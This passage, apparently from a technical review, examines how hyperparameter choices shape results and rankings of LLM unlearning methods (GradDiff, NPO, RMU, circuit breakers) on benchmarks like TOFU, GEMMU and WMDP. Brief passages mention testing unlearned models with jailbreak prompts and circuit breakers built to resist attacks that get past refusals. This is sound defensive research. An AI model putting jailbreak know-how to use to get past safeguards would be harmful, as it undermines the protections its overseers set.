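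Phi-1.5 was much less sensitive to λ. With NPO, its score on the 1% forget set fell from 0.60 before unlearning to between 0.117 and 0.126 for every λ from 1 to 100, so almost any value would have worked. With GradDiff, its score on the 10% set also varied little, from 0.47 to 0.52, but the original model had scored 0.53. GradDiff was insensitive to λ there because no value made the model forget much once calibration had restored its retention.

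These experiments date from 2024 and used models from 2023, so the recommended settings are unlikely to suit a current model. The finding that older methods can compete with newer ones when tuned is more likely to hold, because it depends less on any particular value of λ.

### What seven trials cost

Yang and colleagues studied the search itself on newer models in 2026. Three of them had also worked on the 2024 paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They gave seven unlearning methods seven trials each on TOFU, starting from the settings that each method's inventors recommend. For every trial they computed a quick score based on extraction strength, and they ran the full evaluation only on the winner. The times and search costs for forgetting 10% of the authors were:

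| Model | One GradDiff run (minutes) | One NPO run (minutes) | Full evaluation (minutes) | Quick score (minutes) | GradDiff search (GPU-hours) | NPO search (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.5 | 20.5 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.0 | 31.2 | 3.7 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 31.2 | 3.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

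For the largest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the GradDiff search took about 5 GPU-hours and the NPO search took 8 to 9. Training took up almost all of this time. NPO takes longer per run, probably because it also needs the original model's probabilities.

A few GPU-hours cost little for a single model, but the cost grows when a developer has to repeat the search for each new model, dataset and method. Yang and colleagues argue that this is usually necessary because good settings often fail to carry over. Under the same settings, for instance, the Qwen models lost more of what they should have kept than the Llama models did. For two other benchmarks, MUSE (books and news articles) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge), however, Yang and colleagues report that starting from the best TOFU settings and running five more trials generally found suitable settings faster than a fresh search.

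They chose a budget of seven trials, which covers only a small part of the options they list. GradDiff has three learning rates, three values of λ and four random seeds, or 36 combinations. NPO also has two values of β, which makes 72. SatImp, a method that weights each word by how much of it the model has already forgotten, has 324. Seven trials cover about a fifth of the combinations for GradDiff and 2% of those for SatImp. Running all 72 NPO combinations on the smallest model would take about 25 hours at 20.5 minutes each. They also tune the seed, so part of any gain is luck.

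The range of λ is also a problem. Yang and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Their equation puts λ on the retain term, but their list of settings calls it the "forget weight". If the equation is right, every value is below the ones that Wang and colleagues recommended. If the list is right, the values correspond to retain weights of 5, 2 and 1, which include the 2 recommended for GradDiff but are well below the 20 recommended for NPO. The best value may well be different for these models, but the search behind the NPO results did not cover the range where the method worked best in 2024.

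### A training loss that keeps improving

Yang and colleagues found that stopping a bad trial early because its loss looks poor doesn't work in unlearning, although it does in ordinary fine-tuning. When they mapped the region between the original Llama-3.2-1B and several GradDiff models, the training loss changed steadily in one direction while the test score first improved and then got worse.

Their quick score helps to explain the turn. It is the deviation score from the first section, 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²), where F and R are now extraction strength on the forget set and the retain set. A model that remembers everything (F = 1, R = 1) scores 100, and so does a ruined model (F = 0, R = 0). A run that goes from the first state to the second must pass through its best point on the way, but the unbounded forget loss does not show when that happens. Even the best GradDiff trial on Qwen2.5-7B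 had gone far past its best point, with F = 0.00 and R = 0.20, a score of 79.8.

The same damage can also go unnoticed in the full evaluation. Yang and colleagues' statistical score is the root mean square of an erasing score and a retention score, each out of 10, which favours the higher of the two. That GradDiff model scored 8.0 for erasing and 2.8 for retention, giving a combined score of 6.0, compared with 5.3 for the untouched model.

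They also asked GPT-4o to judge the answers to forget-set questions for fluency, relevance, absence of invented facts, and success in not giving away the forgotten answer. The judged score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one very low mark pulls down the total: three marks of 8 and one of 0.1 give only 0.39. On Llama-3.2-1B the two scores tell different stories:

| Model | Statistical score | Judged language quality |
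|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| GradDiff, best of seven | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| NPO, best of seven | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| LUNAR, best of seven | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| BS-T, best of seven | 7.8 | 7.7 |

GradDiff's statistical score rose from 5.216 to 6.118 while its judged language quality fell from 5.049 to 0.230. A developer who looked only at the statistical score would think the search had succeeded. Neither the quick score nor the statistical score measures fluency, so selecting on them would not reliably have avoided this result, however many trials were run.

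The last two methods in the table, LUNAR and BS-T, did well on all six models with the same seven-trial budget. LUNAR steers the model's internal activity on forget-set questions towards the pattern it shows when it doesn't know an answer. BS-T lowers the probability of the unwanted words and their most likely alternatives. LUNAR's judged quality ranged from 7.1 to 8.1 and BS-T's from 7.3 to 7.7, whereas NPO's ranged from 1.0 to 5.1. This is good evidence that some methods depend much less on luck in the search than others, although two of Yang's co-authors also helped to develop BS-T.

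### Mixing parameters instead of training again

Yang and colleagues are promoting an alternative to tuning, called UnlearningSoup, so they may overstate how badly tuning works. Their method is similar to the calibration step that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, except that the mixed model is the final product.

EfficientSoup is the version for a developer who has done no tuning. It needs two unlearned models, which in the main experiments share the recommended settings and differ only in their random seeds. It uses a binary search to look for the best mixture of the original model and the better unlearned model, computing the quick score after each attempt. A second search then mixes the result with the other unlearned model. If training has gone too far, mixing some of the original model back in restores some of what was lost. In effect, the developer chooses the strength of forgetting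 after training, which takes a few seconds per attempt, instead of choosing λ before training, which takes ten minutes or more per attempt.

For GradDiff on the smallest Llama model, EfficientSoup's two training runs, eight quick scores and one full evaluation take 24 minutes, compared with 76 for the seven-trial search. Across all experiments, Yang and colleagues report speedups of 2.4 to 3.3 times. The smaller speedups come from MUSE and WMDP, which have no quick score, so every mixture needs a full evaluation. The speedup also depends on how many trials the baseline search uses. Using the same times, EfficientSoup would be only about 1.4 times as fast as a three-trial search, but about 16 times as fast as trying all 36 GradDiff combinations.

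The mixed models also scored better. GradDiff's statistical score on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 6.1 to 7.4, and NPO's from 5.7 to 7.1. BS-T, which had less damage to repair, gained only 4%. GradDiff's judged language quality rose from 0.2 to 1.0 but stayed far below the 5.0 the model scored before unlearning.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether EfficientSoup depends on the two models it starts from. For GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B, they used pairs that differed in seed, learning rate or λ (1.0 and 0.5). The final statistical scores were 7.78, 7.69 and 7.78, respectively, compared with 5.64 for the tuned model. Mixing can therefore make the result much less sensitive to the original coefficient, at least over this narrow range. EfficientSoup also has its own setting, the depth of the binary search. Stopping at depth two gave a deviation score of 46, compared with 29 at depth three and 25 at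 depth four.

A developer who already has seven trained models can use PerformanceSoup, which averages their parameters, gives better models more weight and drops any model that makes the average worse. On TOFU, it adds less than 2% to the compute used by the search. For GradDiff on Qwen2.5-7B, an equal average of all seven models had a deviation score of 80.1, slightly worse than the best single model, while PerformanceSoup reached 42.6.

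Neither method can produce forgetting that none of the mixed models has, or repair models that have all broken down in the same way. The search also protects only what the quick score measures. Mixing back towards the original could in principle restore forgotten material in a form that extraction strength misses, so Yang and colleagues tested the models with French translations, jailbreak prompts and one epoch of retraining on the forget set. The mixed models held up about as well as the tuned ones. Retraining weakened the forgetting in both. For GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B, the erasing score fell from 7.6 to 6.2 for the tuned model and from 8.9 to 6.9 for the mixed one.

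### Choosing which words to forget

Reducing the conflict between the forget and retain losses also makes them easier to balance. In the sentence "She was born in Lisbon", only the last word contains anything to forget. Lowering the probability of "was born in" damages the model's English for no benefit. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) multiplies the forget loss of each word in the forget set by a weight z between 0 and 1. A small scoring function learns these weights during unlearning by favouring words that the model can forget without raising the retain loss.

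The method adds three coefficients. ρ is the share of words to forget, λ_H scales a penalty that pushes each word's weight towards 0 or 1, and λ_ρ scales a penalty that keeps the average weight near ρ. Yüce and colleagues prove that, under an idealised separation between words to forget and ordinary words, setting ρ at or below the true share selects only words that should be forgotten. A higher ρ must also include ordinary words. If this holds in practice, a developer who is unsure of the true share should start with a low ρ. The proof also requires a forget loss with a lower bound, which rules out GradDiff's plain negated loss.

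The share ρ also acts as a loss coefficient. Every weight starts at ½, so the forget term begins at half its usual strength, and with ρ = 0.2 the total weight on the forget set falls to about a fifth. A developer who adds the method to an existing loss and keeps the old λ therefore changes both the choice of words and the balance between forgetting and retention. To measure how much the choice of words contributes, an experiment would also need to retune λ for the version without word weights.

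## Ranking unlearning methods: one shared setting or a search for each

Papers on new unlearning methods usually include a table that ranks the new method above older ones. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of GradDiff and NPO on TOFU depends on λ. Two later studies tuned each method separately, yet one ranked GradDiff at or near the top and the other ranked it last.

### A learning rate that decides the winner

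Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested nine methods on models that take images and text as input. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models learned about in pre-training. Each method trains on five images of each subject, and the test uses ten others with reworded questions. The final score is the average result on the retain set minus the average on the forget set, both out of 100.

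The ranking of two of the methods on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B changed with the learning rate they shared. The two were KL minimisation, which is the KL variant of GradDiff, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on forget-set examples. RMU won clearly at 0.00001, where KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

A later search chose a rate of 0.00005 for both methods, so the second result is the better guide for this pair. That rate would suit few of the other methods. On LLaVA, the chosen rates ran from 0.000001 for plain gradient ascent to 0.0002 for IDK, which trains the model to decline forget-set questions. IDK can also stop working abruptly as the rate is lowered. On questions about fruit, it worked on Qwen3-VL-8B only at 0.0002 and had almost no effect at 0.00001, 0.00005 or 0.0001.

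Most earlier benchmarks for such models nevertheless gave every method the same settings:

| Benchmark | Year | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| MMUBench | 2024 | One for all methods |
| MLLMU-Bench | 2025 | One for all methods |
| FIUBench | 2025 | Separate for each method |
| CLEAR | 2025 | One for all methods |
| PEBench | 2025 | Separate for each method |
| UMU-Bench | 2025 | One for all methods |
| PULSE | 2025 | Not listed |
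| OFFSIDE | 2026 | One for all methods |

Chew and colleagues looked at the released code when a paper didn't describe its settings. The entry for PEBench is doubtful, because their introduction cites it as an example of identical settings.

For GEMMU, they tried four learning rates for each method except MANU, which has none, and chose the best setting using only the training images. NPO, SCRUB and RMU also got three values of one further coefficient. Averaging their published test results gives these scores:

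| Method | How it works | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Negated forget loss plus ordinary retain loss | 60.9 (1st) | 53.6 (2nd) |
| IDK | Trains the model to decline | 34.4 (2nd) | 31.4 (3rd) |
| KL minimisation | GradDiff with a KL retain term | 34.0 (3rd) | 0.6 (7th) |
| SCRUB | Moves predictions away from the original model's on the forget set only | 31.1 (4th) | 59.0 (1st) |
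| RMU | Disrupts internal activity | 17.9 (5th) | 31.3 (4th) |
| MANU | Removes selected neurons | 4.2 (6th) | 21.6 (5th) |
| LLMU | Gradient ascent plus unrelated answers | 1.6 (7th) | 1.2 (6th) |
| Gradient ascent | Negated loss on the forget set only | 0.0 (8th) | −0.6 (8th) |
| NPO | Gradient ascent that fades as the model forgets | −0.1 (9th) | −1.2 (9th) |

GradDiff leads by 26 points on LLaVA, and the top two methods on Qwen lead the rest by more than 20. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even though Chew and colleagues used only one random seed. Third and fourth place on Qwen are effectively tied.

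MANU, a 2025 method, beat GradDiff on MLLMU-Bench, where all methods shared the same settings. In GEMMU, GradDiff beats MANU, but the data and the test also differ, so tuning may not be the cause. The reversal between KL minimisation and RMU is clearer evidence that tuning can change rankings, though it concerns one pair of methods on one model.

The search was narrow. In 12 of the 16 searches over learning rates, the best value was the highest or lowest one tried, so a better value may lie outside the range. KL minimisation is the clearest example. On LLaVA, it did nothing at 0.00001 and came third at 0.00005. On Qwen, the highest rate tried was 0.00002, and the method came seventh after barely changing the model. It may work badly on Qwen, but we can't tell without trying higher rates. Chew and colleagues also tuned the extra coefficients of SCRUB and RMU at a learning rate of 0.00001,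 then used rates ten and five times as high. They didn't tune the loss coefficient λ for GradDiff or KL minimisation at all.

### Twenty-seven trials and two rankings

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using Llama-3.2-1B. It gave each method 27 trials, although the values it lists make only 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO.

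Each model received scores for memorisation (a higher score means less memorisation remains), utility and privacy. The privacy score relies on membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. The score is high when these attacks give similar results on the unlearned model and on a reference model that was never trained on the forget set.

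A developer normally has no such reference model, because avoiding that retraining is the purpose of unlearning. Dorna and colleagues therefore chose each method's best trial using only memorisation and utility, then added privacy for the final ranking. They also published a ranking of the same models without privacy. Both rankings use the harmonic mean:

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
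|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model's probabilities. AltPO trains the model to give invented answers, and the two Idk methods train it to say "I don't know". UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the forget-set answer.

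When privacy is left out of the overall score, GradDiff moves from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The trained models are the same in both rankings, so the whole change comes from how the scores are combined. The harmonic mean of three scores can't exceed three times the lowest. GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 therefore limits its overall score to about 0.01, however high its other two scores are. For AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO the limit is about 0.18, which is why their overall scores are so close.

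The selection rule probably made GradDiff's result worse. Selecting on memorisation and utility favours a trial that forgets as much as possible while staying useful, but forgetting too much then lowers the privacy score. A GradDiff trial that forgot less might have ranked higher. Dorna and colleagues warn that the choice of selection metric can change the order of methods, but they don't repeat the selection with another metric to measure the effect. Other researchers could do this with the models they have released.

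Leaving privacy out causes a different problem, because the ranking then rewards a method for making the model worse at the forgotten questions than if it had never learned the answers. The reference model, which never saw the forget set, scores 0.31 for memorisation and 0.99 for utility, a harmonic mean of about 0.47. (*OpenUnlearning* prints 0.58, which seems to be the figure with privacy included.) Six of the eight methods score higher than the reference model.

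### Why GradDiff came both first and last

GEMMU's score does not measure privacy, and it keeps rising until accuracy on the forget set reaches zero. It is similar in that respect to the *OpenUnlearning* ranking without privacy, and GradDiff does well in both. The choice of metric therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement.

GEMMU's results also show signs of excessive forgetting. After GradDiff, LLaVA answered 0% of the forget set's text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. The multiple-choice questions in GEMMU's published examples have four options, so a model that was never trained on the subject would get about 25% right by guessing.

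The average can also hide worse performance on the retain set. On that set's multiple-choice questions with images, GradDiff cut LLaVA's accuracy from 72% to 48%. But the model's average across all types of retain question rose from 57 to 63, because further training on the retained concepts improved its other answers.

The tasks also differ. TOFU's facts come from a short fine-tuning run, whereas most of GEMMU's come from pre-training. When Chew and colleagues ran NPO with the same settings on both kinds of knowledge, performance on fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on pre-trained knowledge fell much more slowly. Settings that are too aggressive on TOFU may therefore be moderate on GEMMU. Chew and colleagues also saved the model after each of eight epochs and kept the version with the best training score. This probably helps GradDiff, because its forget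 loss is unbounded and the stopping point therefore matters. Dorna and colleagues don't list the stopping point among the settings they tuned.

A developer removing weapon instructions from a model may accept accuracy far below chance on the forget set, as long as the model stays useful. The same result could be a privacy problem for someone who has asked a company to delete their data, because unusually low probabilities can reveal which texts were removed.

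### Shared settings and equal trials

A shared setting needs the least compute. Comparing GEMMU's methods this way takes nine configurations per model, while the search used 42. Other researchers can easily repeat the comparison, and no author can quietly run more trials on their own method. However, somebody still has to choose the setting. If authors found it while developing their own method, it already reflects the extra tuning that the rule was supposed to exclude.

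Chew and colleagues suggest that sensitivity is partly a feature of models that read images, since shared settings are common in text-only work. However, the TOFU results with different values of λ are evidence against relying on shared settings in text-only work too. Sharing some settings and tuning the rest is easier to defend. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a paper on text-only unlearning, keeps the optimiser, batch size, training length and random seed the same for all methods, but tunes the learning rate and loss coefficients for each. Even this can favour one method, because the best training length depends on the loss.

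Giving every method the same number of trials limits hidden tuning effort without forcing them all to use one setting. Yüce and colleagues gave each method 50 trials on TOFU and used the settings from its original paper in the first trial. This protects older methods if the search misses values already known to work.

Giving every method the same number of trials still favours methods with fewer coefficients. Suppose a third of the values searched for each coefficient work, and the coefficients don't affect one another. A random trial then works with probability 1/9 for a method with two coefficients and 1/27 for one with three. With 27 trials, the chance of finding at least one working setting is 96% for the first method and 64% for the second. The second would need about 84 trials to reach 96%.

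The grids in *OpenUnlearning* show the same trade-off. GradDiff has two tuned settings, so Dorna and colleagues could try five learning rates and four retain weights. NPO has three tuned settings, and they tried only three values of each. The highest retain weight they tried for NPO was 5, although Wang and colleagues had recommended 20 for a larger model with a KL retain term.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who can run only 27 trials has the same odds of finding a good setting, so a method that is hard to tune deserves a lower rank. A researcher who wants to know which loss can produce the best model needs a search large enough that the number of coefficients no longer affects the result.

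### Equal compute

The same number of trials can also take very different amounts of compute. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-1B, an NPO run took almost twice as long as a GradDiff run. With equal compute, GradDiff would therefore get almost twice as many trials, which is reasonable if the developer pays for compute by the hour.

In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) test methods on questions about invented people with generated faces, where most of the forget set comes from one demographic group. They limit each run to the time GradDiff takes to make one pass through the forget set and one through part of the retain set. They run every other method for that long with various settings, including learning rates between 0.0000001 and 0.001, and keep its best run. They don't report how many settings they tried, so some methods could still have had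 a larger search than others.

Their main score measures how far a model is, on average, from one that was retrained without the forget set and has no demographic bias, so it penalises both too little and too much forgetting. Leaving aside one method that had extra information about the groups, GradDiff came fifth, fourth, second and fourth out of eight in the main tests. In the first, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it still answered 40% of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 17% for the retrained model. GradDiff forgot too little here but too much in *OpenUnlearning*. The short time limit is a likely reason, though the task and the models also differ.

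LUNAR was one of the two best methods in Yang and colleagues' TOFU tests, but it did badly here. On Idefics3-8B, it barely reduced accuracy on the forget set, from 71% to 70% in one test. On Qwen, it cut accuracy on the retain set from 67% to 17%. The cause could be the time limit, the new task or the adaptation of a text method to images. A clock-time limit also favors efficient code and gives slower methods fewer training steps.

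### Comparing more than the best trial

Under any of these rules, a paper can still compare methods using one chosen run each. *RepSelect* (2026), which presents an unlearning method designed to resist retraining, gives each method 30 trials and first reports the average of the best ten. Its appendix acknowledges that this favours methods whose results vary widely, so it repeats the comparison with the median trial. At the median, the older methods achieve almost no unlearning in most tests, while RepSelect keeps most of its advantage.

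The median shows how a method performs without a lucky setting, but it depends on the range searched. Adding many useless values to the range would lower the median even if the best setting stayed the same. RepSelect also has an advantage when methods are compared by median, because its developers can rescale its update with little compute to fit the limit on damage to the model. A typical RepSelect trial has already had its strength adjusted this way, which may not be true of a typical trial of an older method.

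*Forget What Comes Next* reports the Pareto front of all runs for each method instead of choosing one trial. It searches from settings that barely change the model to ones that reach the target level of forgetting, and adds trials where small changes in settings have large effects. This may give sensitive methods more trials and therefore an advantage, since an extra trial can improve a front but can't make it worse.

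Of the top two methods on Qwen in GEMMU, GradDiff was better at forgetting and SCRUB at retention. GradDiff averaged 7.6 on the forget set and 61.2 on the retain set, while SCRUB averaged 16.4 and 75.4. SCRUB ranked first because Chew and colleagues weighted the two sets equally, but GradDiff would rank first if a point of forgetting counted for more than about 1.6 points of retention.

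## RMU and circuit breakers: coefficients tied to the model's internal scale

GradDiff, NPO and KL minimisation all compute their losses from the probabilities a model gives to words. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), whose ranking against KL minimisation reversed with the learning rate, computes its loss from the model's internal activations. One of its coefficients is a length measured on the scale of those activations, which differs between models and between layers.

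### Activations and the RMU loss

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For every word or piece of a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list is a vector with a direction and a length. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, so the list (3, 4) has length 5.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the RMU loss as:

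L_RMU = mean over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation vector for text x at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the corresponding vector in the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training. The first term pulls the activations for all hazardous texts towards a single meaningless point at distance c from zero. Later layers then receive little usable information about the text, so the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

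RMU's forget term can't fall below 0, so training can't lower it without limit, as it can with GradDiff's negated loss. The developer still has to choose the steering coefficient c, the retain weight α, the layer, the learning rate and the number of steps.

### The values researchers chose

Dang and colleagues credit RMU to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. One version of that paper describes a related method, CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning), which has the same retain term but a forget term that pushes each activation away from its original position by c times a control vector. This vector is the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that calls it a novice in a hazardous subject and its activations for a prompt that calls it an expert.

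Li and colleagues searched over the layer, five training lengths and values of α from 1 to 10,000. For Zephyr-7B, a full grid would take about 750 runs. They chose α = 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and α = 7 for Yi-34B, and set c to 50. CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, Zephyr lost 1.5 points and Yi lost 3.9.

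Published settings for RMU itself are just as scattered. Dang and colleagues use c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 on Zephyr-7B. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) retuned the method and arrived at c = 20 and α = 90. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses different values for two datasets, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) does so for two sizes of forget set. The table gives α as the ratio of the retain weight to the forget weight:

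| Source | Method | Model or task | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CUT | Zephyr-7B | 50 | 5,000 |
| Li and colleagues | CUT | Yi-34B | 50 | 7 |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU | Zephyr-7B | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* | RMU | Gradual unlearning over eight checkpoints | 20 | 90 |
| *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* | RMU | MMLU dataset | 10 | 8 |
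| *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* | RMU | Years dataset | 15 | 4 |
| *Temper-Then-Tilt* | RMU | Llama-3.1-8B, 5% forget set | 1 | 1 |
| *Temper-Then-Tilt* | RMU | Llama-3.1-8B, 10% forget set | 1 | 0.1 |

The two values of c for CUT aren't comparable with the others, because CUT's control vector need not have length 1.

The retuned settings in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* differ from Dang and colleagues' mainly in the two coefficients, since both papers train layers 5 to 7 at a learning rate of 0.00005. The retuned target is three times as far from zero, and the retain weight is 13 times lower. If the activations are short compared with c, the forget gradient at the start is roughly proportional to c, so the retuned settings shift the balance about 40-fold towards forgetting. Neither choice is necessarily a mistake, because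 the retuning aimed for steady progress across eight saved checkpoints as well as a high unlearning score at the end, and a developer who wants only the best final model doesn't need steady progress.

### Why a steering coefficient does not transfer

Suppose c = 6.5 and the random direction is at right angles to the activation. If the activation has length 2, adding 6.5 in the random direction turns it by 73 degrees, and later layers receive something quite different. If it has length 50, the same addition turns it by only 7 degrees. The target is also much shorter than the second activation, so most of the forget gradient goes into shrinking the activation instead of turning it. (These lengths are invented.)

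Dang and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They kept c at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B and varied the chosen layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and did poorly at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations for hazardous text began with norms below 6.5 and grew towards that value during training. In the later layers, the norms began above 6.5 and stayed there, so the forget loss did not converge.

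Layers differ in how strongly they respond to a disturbance, as well as in the length of their activations. When Dang and colleagues added a fixed disturbance to the activations, the relative effect was smaller in deeper layers, and its size varied among Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A later layer may therefore need a larger c than its longer activations alone would require. Raising c lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions but also caused a significant drop on MMLU, so using a very large c at every layer does not solve the problem.

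Their alternative, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with β‖h₀(x)‖, where ‖h₀(x)‖ is the length of the original activation for that text. With β = 5, the target is always five times as long as the original activation, whatever the layer or model. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, the results were:

| | Hazardous biology (%) | Hazardous cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
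| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

At this layer the adaptive version gains little. Both methods reduce accuracy on the hazardous questions to near the guessing rate, and Adaptive RMU loses another 1.8 points on MMLU. It helps much more at other layers, so its main benefit is protection against a poor choice of layer. Averaged over layers 3 to 10, it lowered biology accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU did, compared with 5.1 points more at layer 7. Over layers 11 to 31, the average difference was 15.6 points.

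### What the adaptive version leaves open

The developer still has to choose β, α and the layer, and Dang and colleagues, who tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10, acknowledge that this leaves the tuning problem partly unsolved. Adaptive RMU does reduce the search, because one value of β worked for most layers of Zephyr-7B. The large reduction they claim is somewhat overstated, because they compare a grid search over c and every layer for RMU with a search over β at a given layer for Adaptive RMU, and RMU at a given layer also needs only a search over c.

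Adapting c to the length of the activations also doesn't help with choosing α. If every activation in a model were ten times as long and c rose to match, both terms of the RMU loss would be a hundred times as large and the best α would stay the same. The same holds for CUT, whose control vector grows with the activations. A difference in internal scale alone therefore can't explain why Li and colleagues used α = 5,000 for one model and 7 for another. The cause could be the data, the layer, the training length or a wide working range in which many values do equally well. Their coarse search doesn't distinguish between these.

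*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that the best α varied substantially across models and datasets for both RMU and Adaptive RMU. To address this, the paper uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust α during training in whichever direction lowers the total loss. Like any coefficient that training can adjust, α may shrink towards zero at the expense of retention unless something else prevents this.

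Recent papers also search very different ranges for c:

- *Temper-Then-Tilt* searched from 1 to 10 and chose 1 both times, so a lower value might have been better.
- *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tried seven values from 0.5 to 100 at each of three layers.
- *CRISP* (2025) covered 2 to 1,000 and evaluated 200 configurations for each method with Bayesian optimisation.

The search in *CRISP* chose a larger c for biology than for cybersecurity on Gemma-2-2B (1,000 versus 100), but a smaller one on Llama-3.1-8B (30 versus 100). Little can be inferred from each value, because the search changed c, the learning rate and a coefficient the paper calls "intervention strength" together, and the winning combination doesn't show how much worse neighbouring values of c would have been. *Forget What Comes Next* ran RMU nine times on one task, with three values of c at each of three learning rates,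 but the resulting Pareto front doesn't show the separate effect of c.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, apply a similar idea to harmful answers in general. Their method disrupts the activations that occur while a model is producing a harmful answer, so it should work whichever trick a user has employed to get past the model's refusals. They considered RMU's forget term but say that the length of its random target needs "extensive tuning". Their own rerouting loss has no target length:

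L_reroute = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points in the same direction as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. Training turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals, and then this loss stops. For ordinary text, the retain loss is the distance from the original activation, this time without squaring:

L_retain = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖

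The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

| Point in training | Rerouting weight | Retain weight | Retain weight ÷ rerouting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, t = 0 | α | 0 | 0 |
| Middle, t = T/2 | 0.75α | 0.25α | 1/3 |
| End, t = T | 0.5α | 0.5α | 1 |

Training therefore starts with almost pure rerouting and ends with equal weights, and the retain loss never has the larger weight. Because α multiplies both losses, it doesn't affect the balance between them, and with Adam it barely changes the size of each step either. Increasing the number of steps T changes the loss at every step as well as adding steps. At step 250, a run of 250 steps has reached equal weights, whereas a run of 500 steps still gives rerouting three times the weight of retention.

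The model's internal scale also affects the balance between the retain and rerouting losses. The gradient of the retain loss with respect to the activation has length 1, however long the activation is. The gradient of the cosine has length sin θ/‖h(x)‖, where θ is the angle the activation has turned. At 30 degrees, the cosine gradient has length 0.05 for an activation of length 10 and 0.005 for one of length 100. With equal weights, the retain gradient is 20 times as large as the rerouting gradient in the first case and 200 times as large in the second. A schedule that suits one model may therefore hold back rerouting in another with longer activations.

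On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten tests, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00). On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

Zou and colleagues report choosing the hyperparameters using ready-made attacks from the validation set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They apply the losses at layers 10 and 20 and reuse this configuration for models that call software tools. The ablations in the main text change the training data and the form of the loss, but not α or T. In one, removing refusal examples from the retain set made the model more resistant to attack but less capable, so the data mix acted as another coefficient.

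They also report that the RMU loss failed to converge in their setting, where they describe its target as a random vector of length 1. Dang and colleagues found that RMU failed on Zephyr-7B wherever the activations were longer than the target, which may explain this result. If the activations at layers 10 and 20 were longer than 1, the failure is evidence against using an untuned target length, but it is not much evidence about RMU with a suitable one.

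### Reruns on other models

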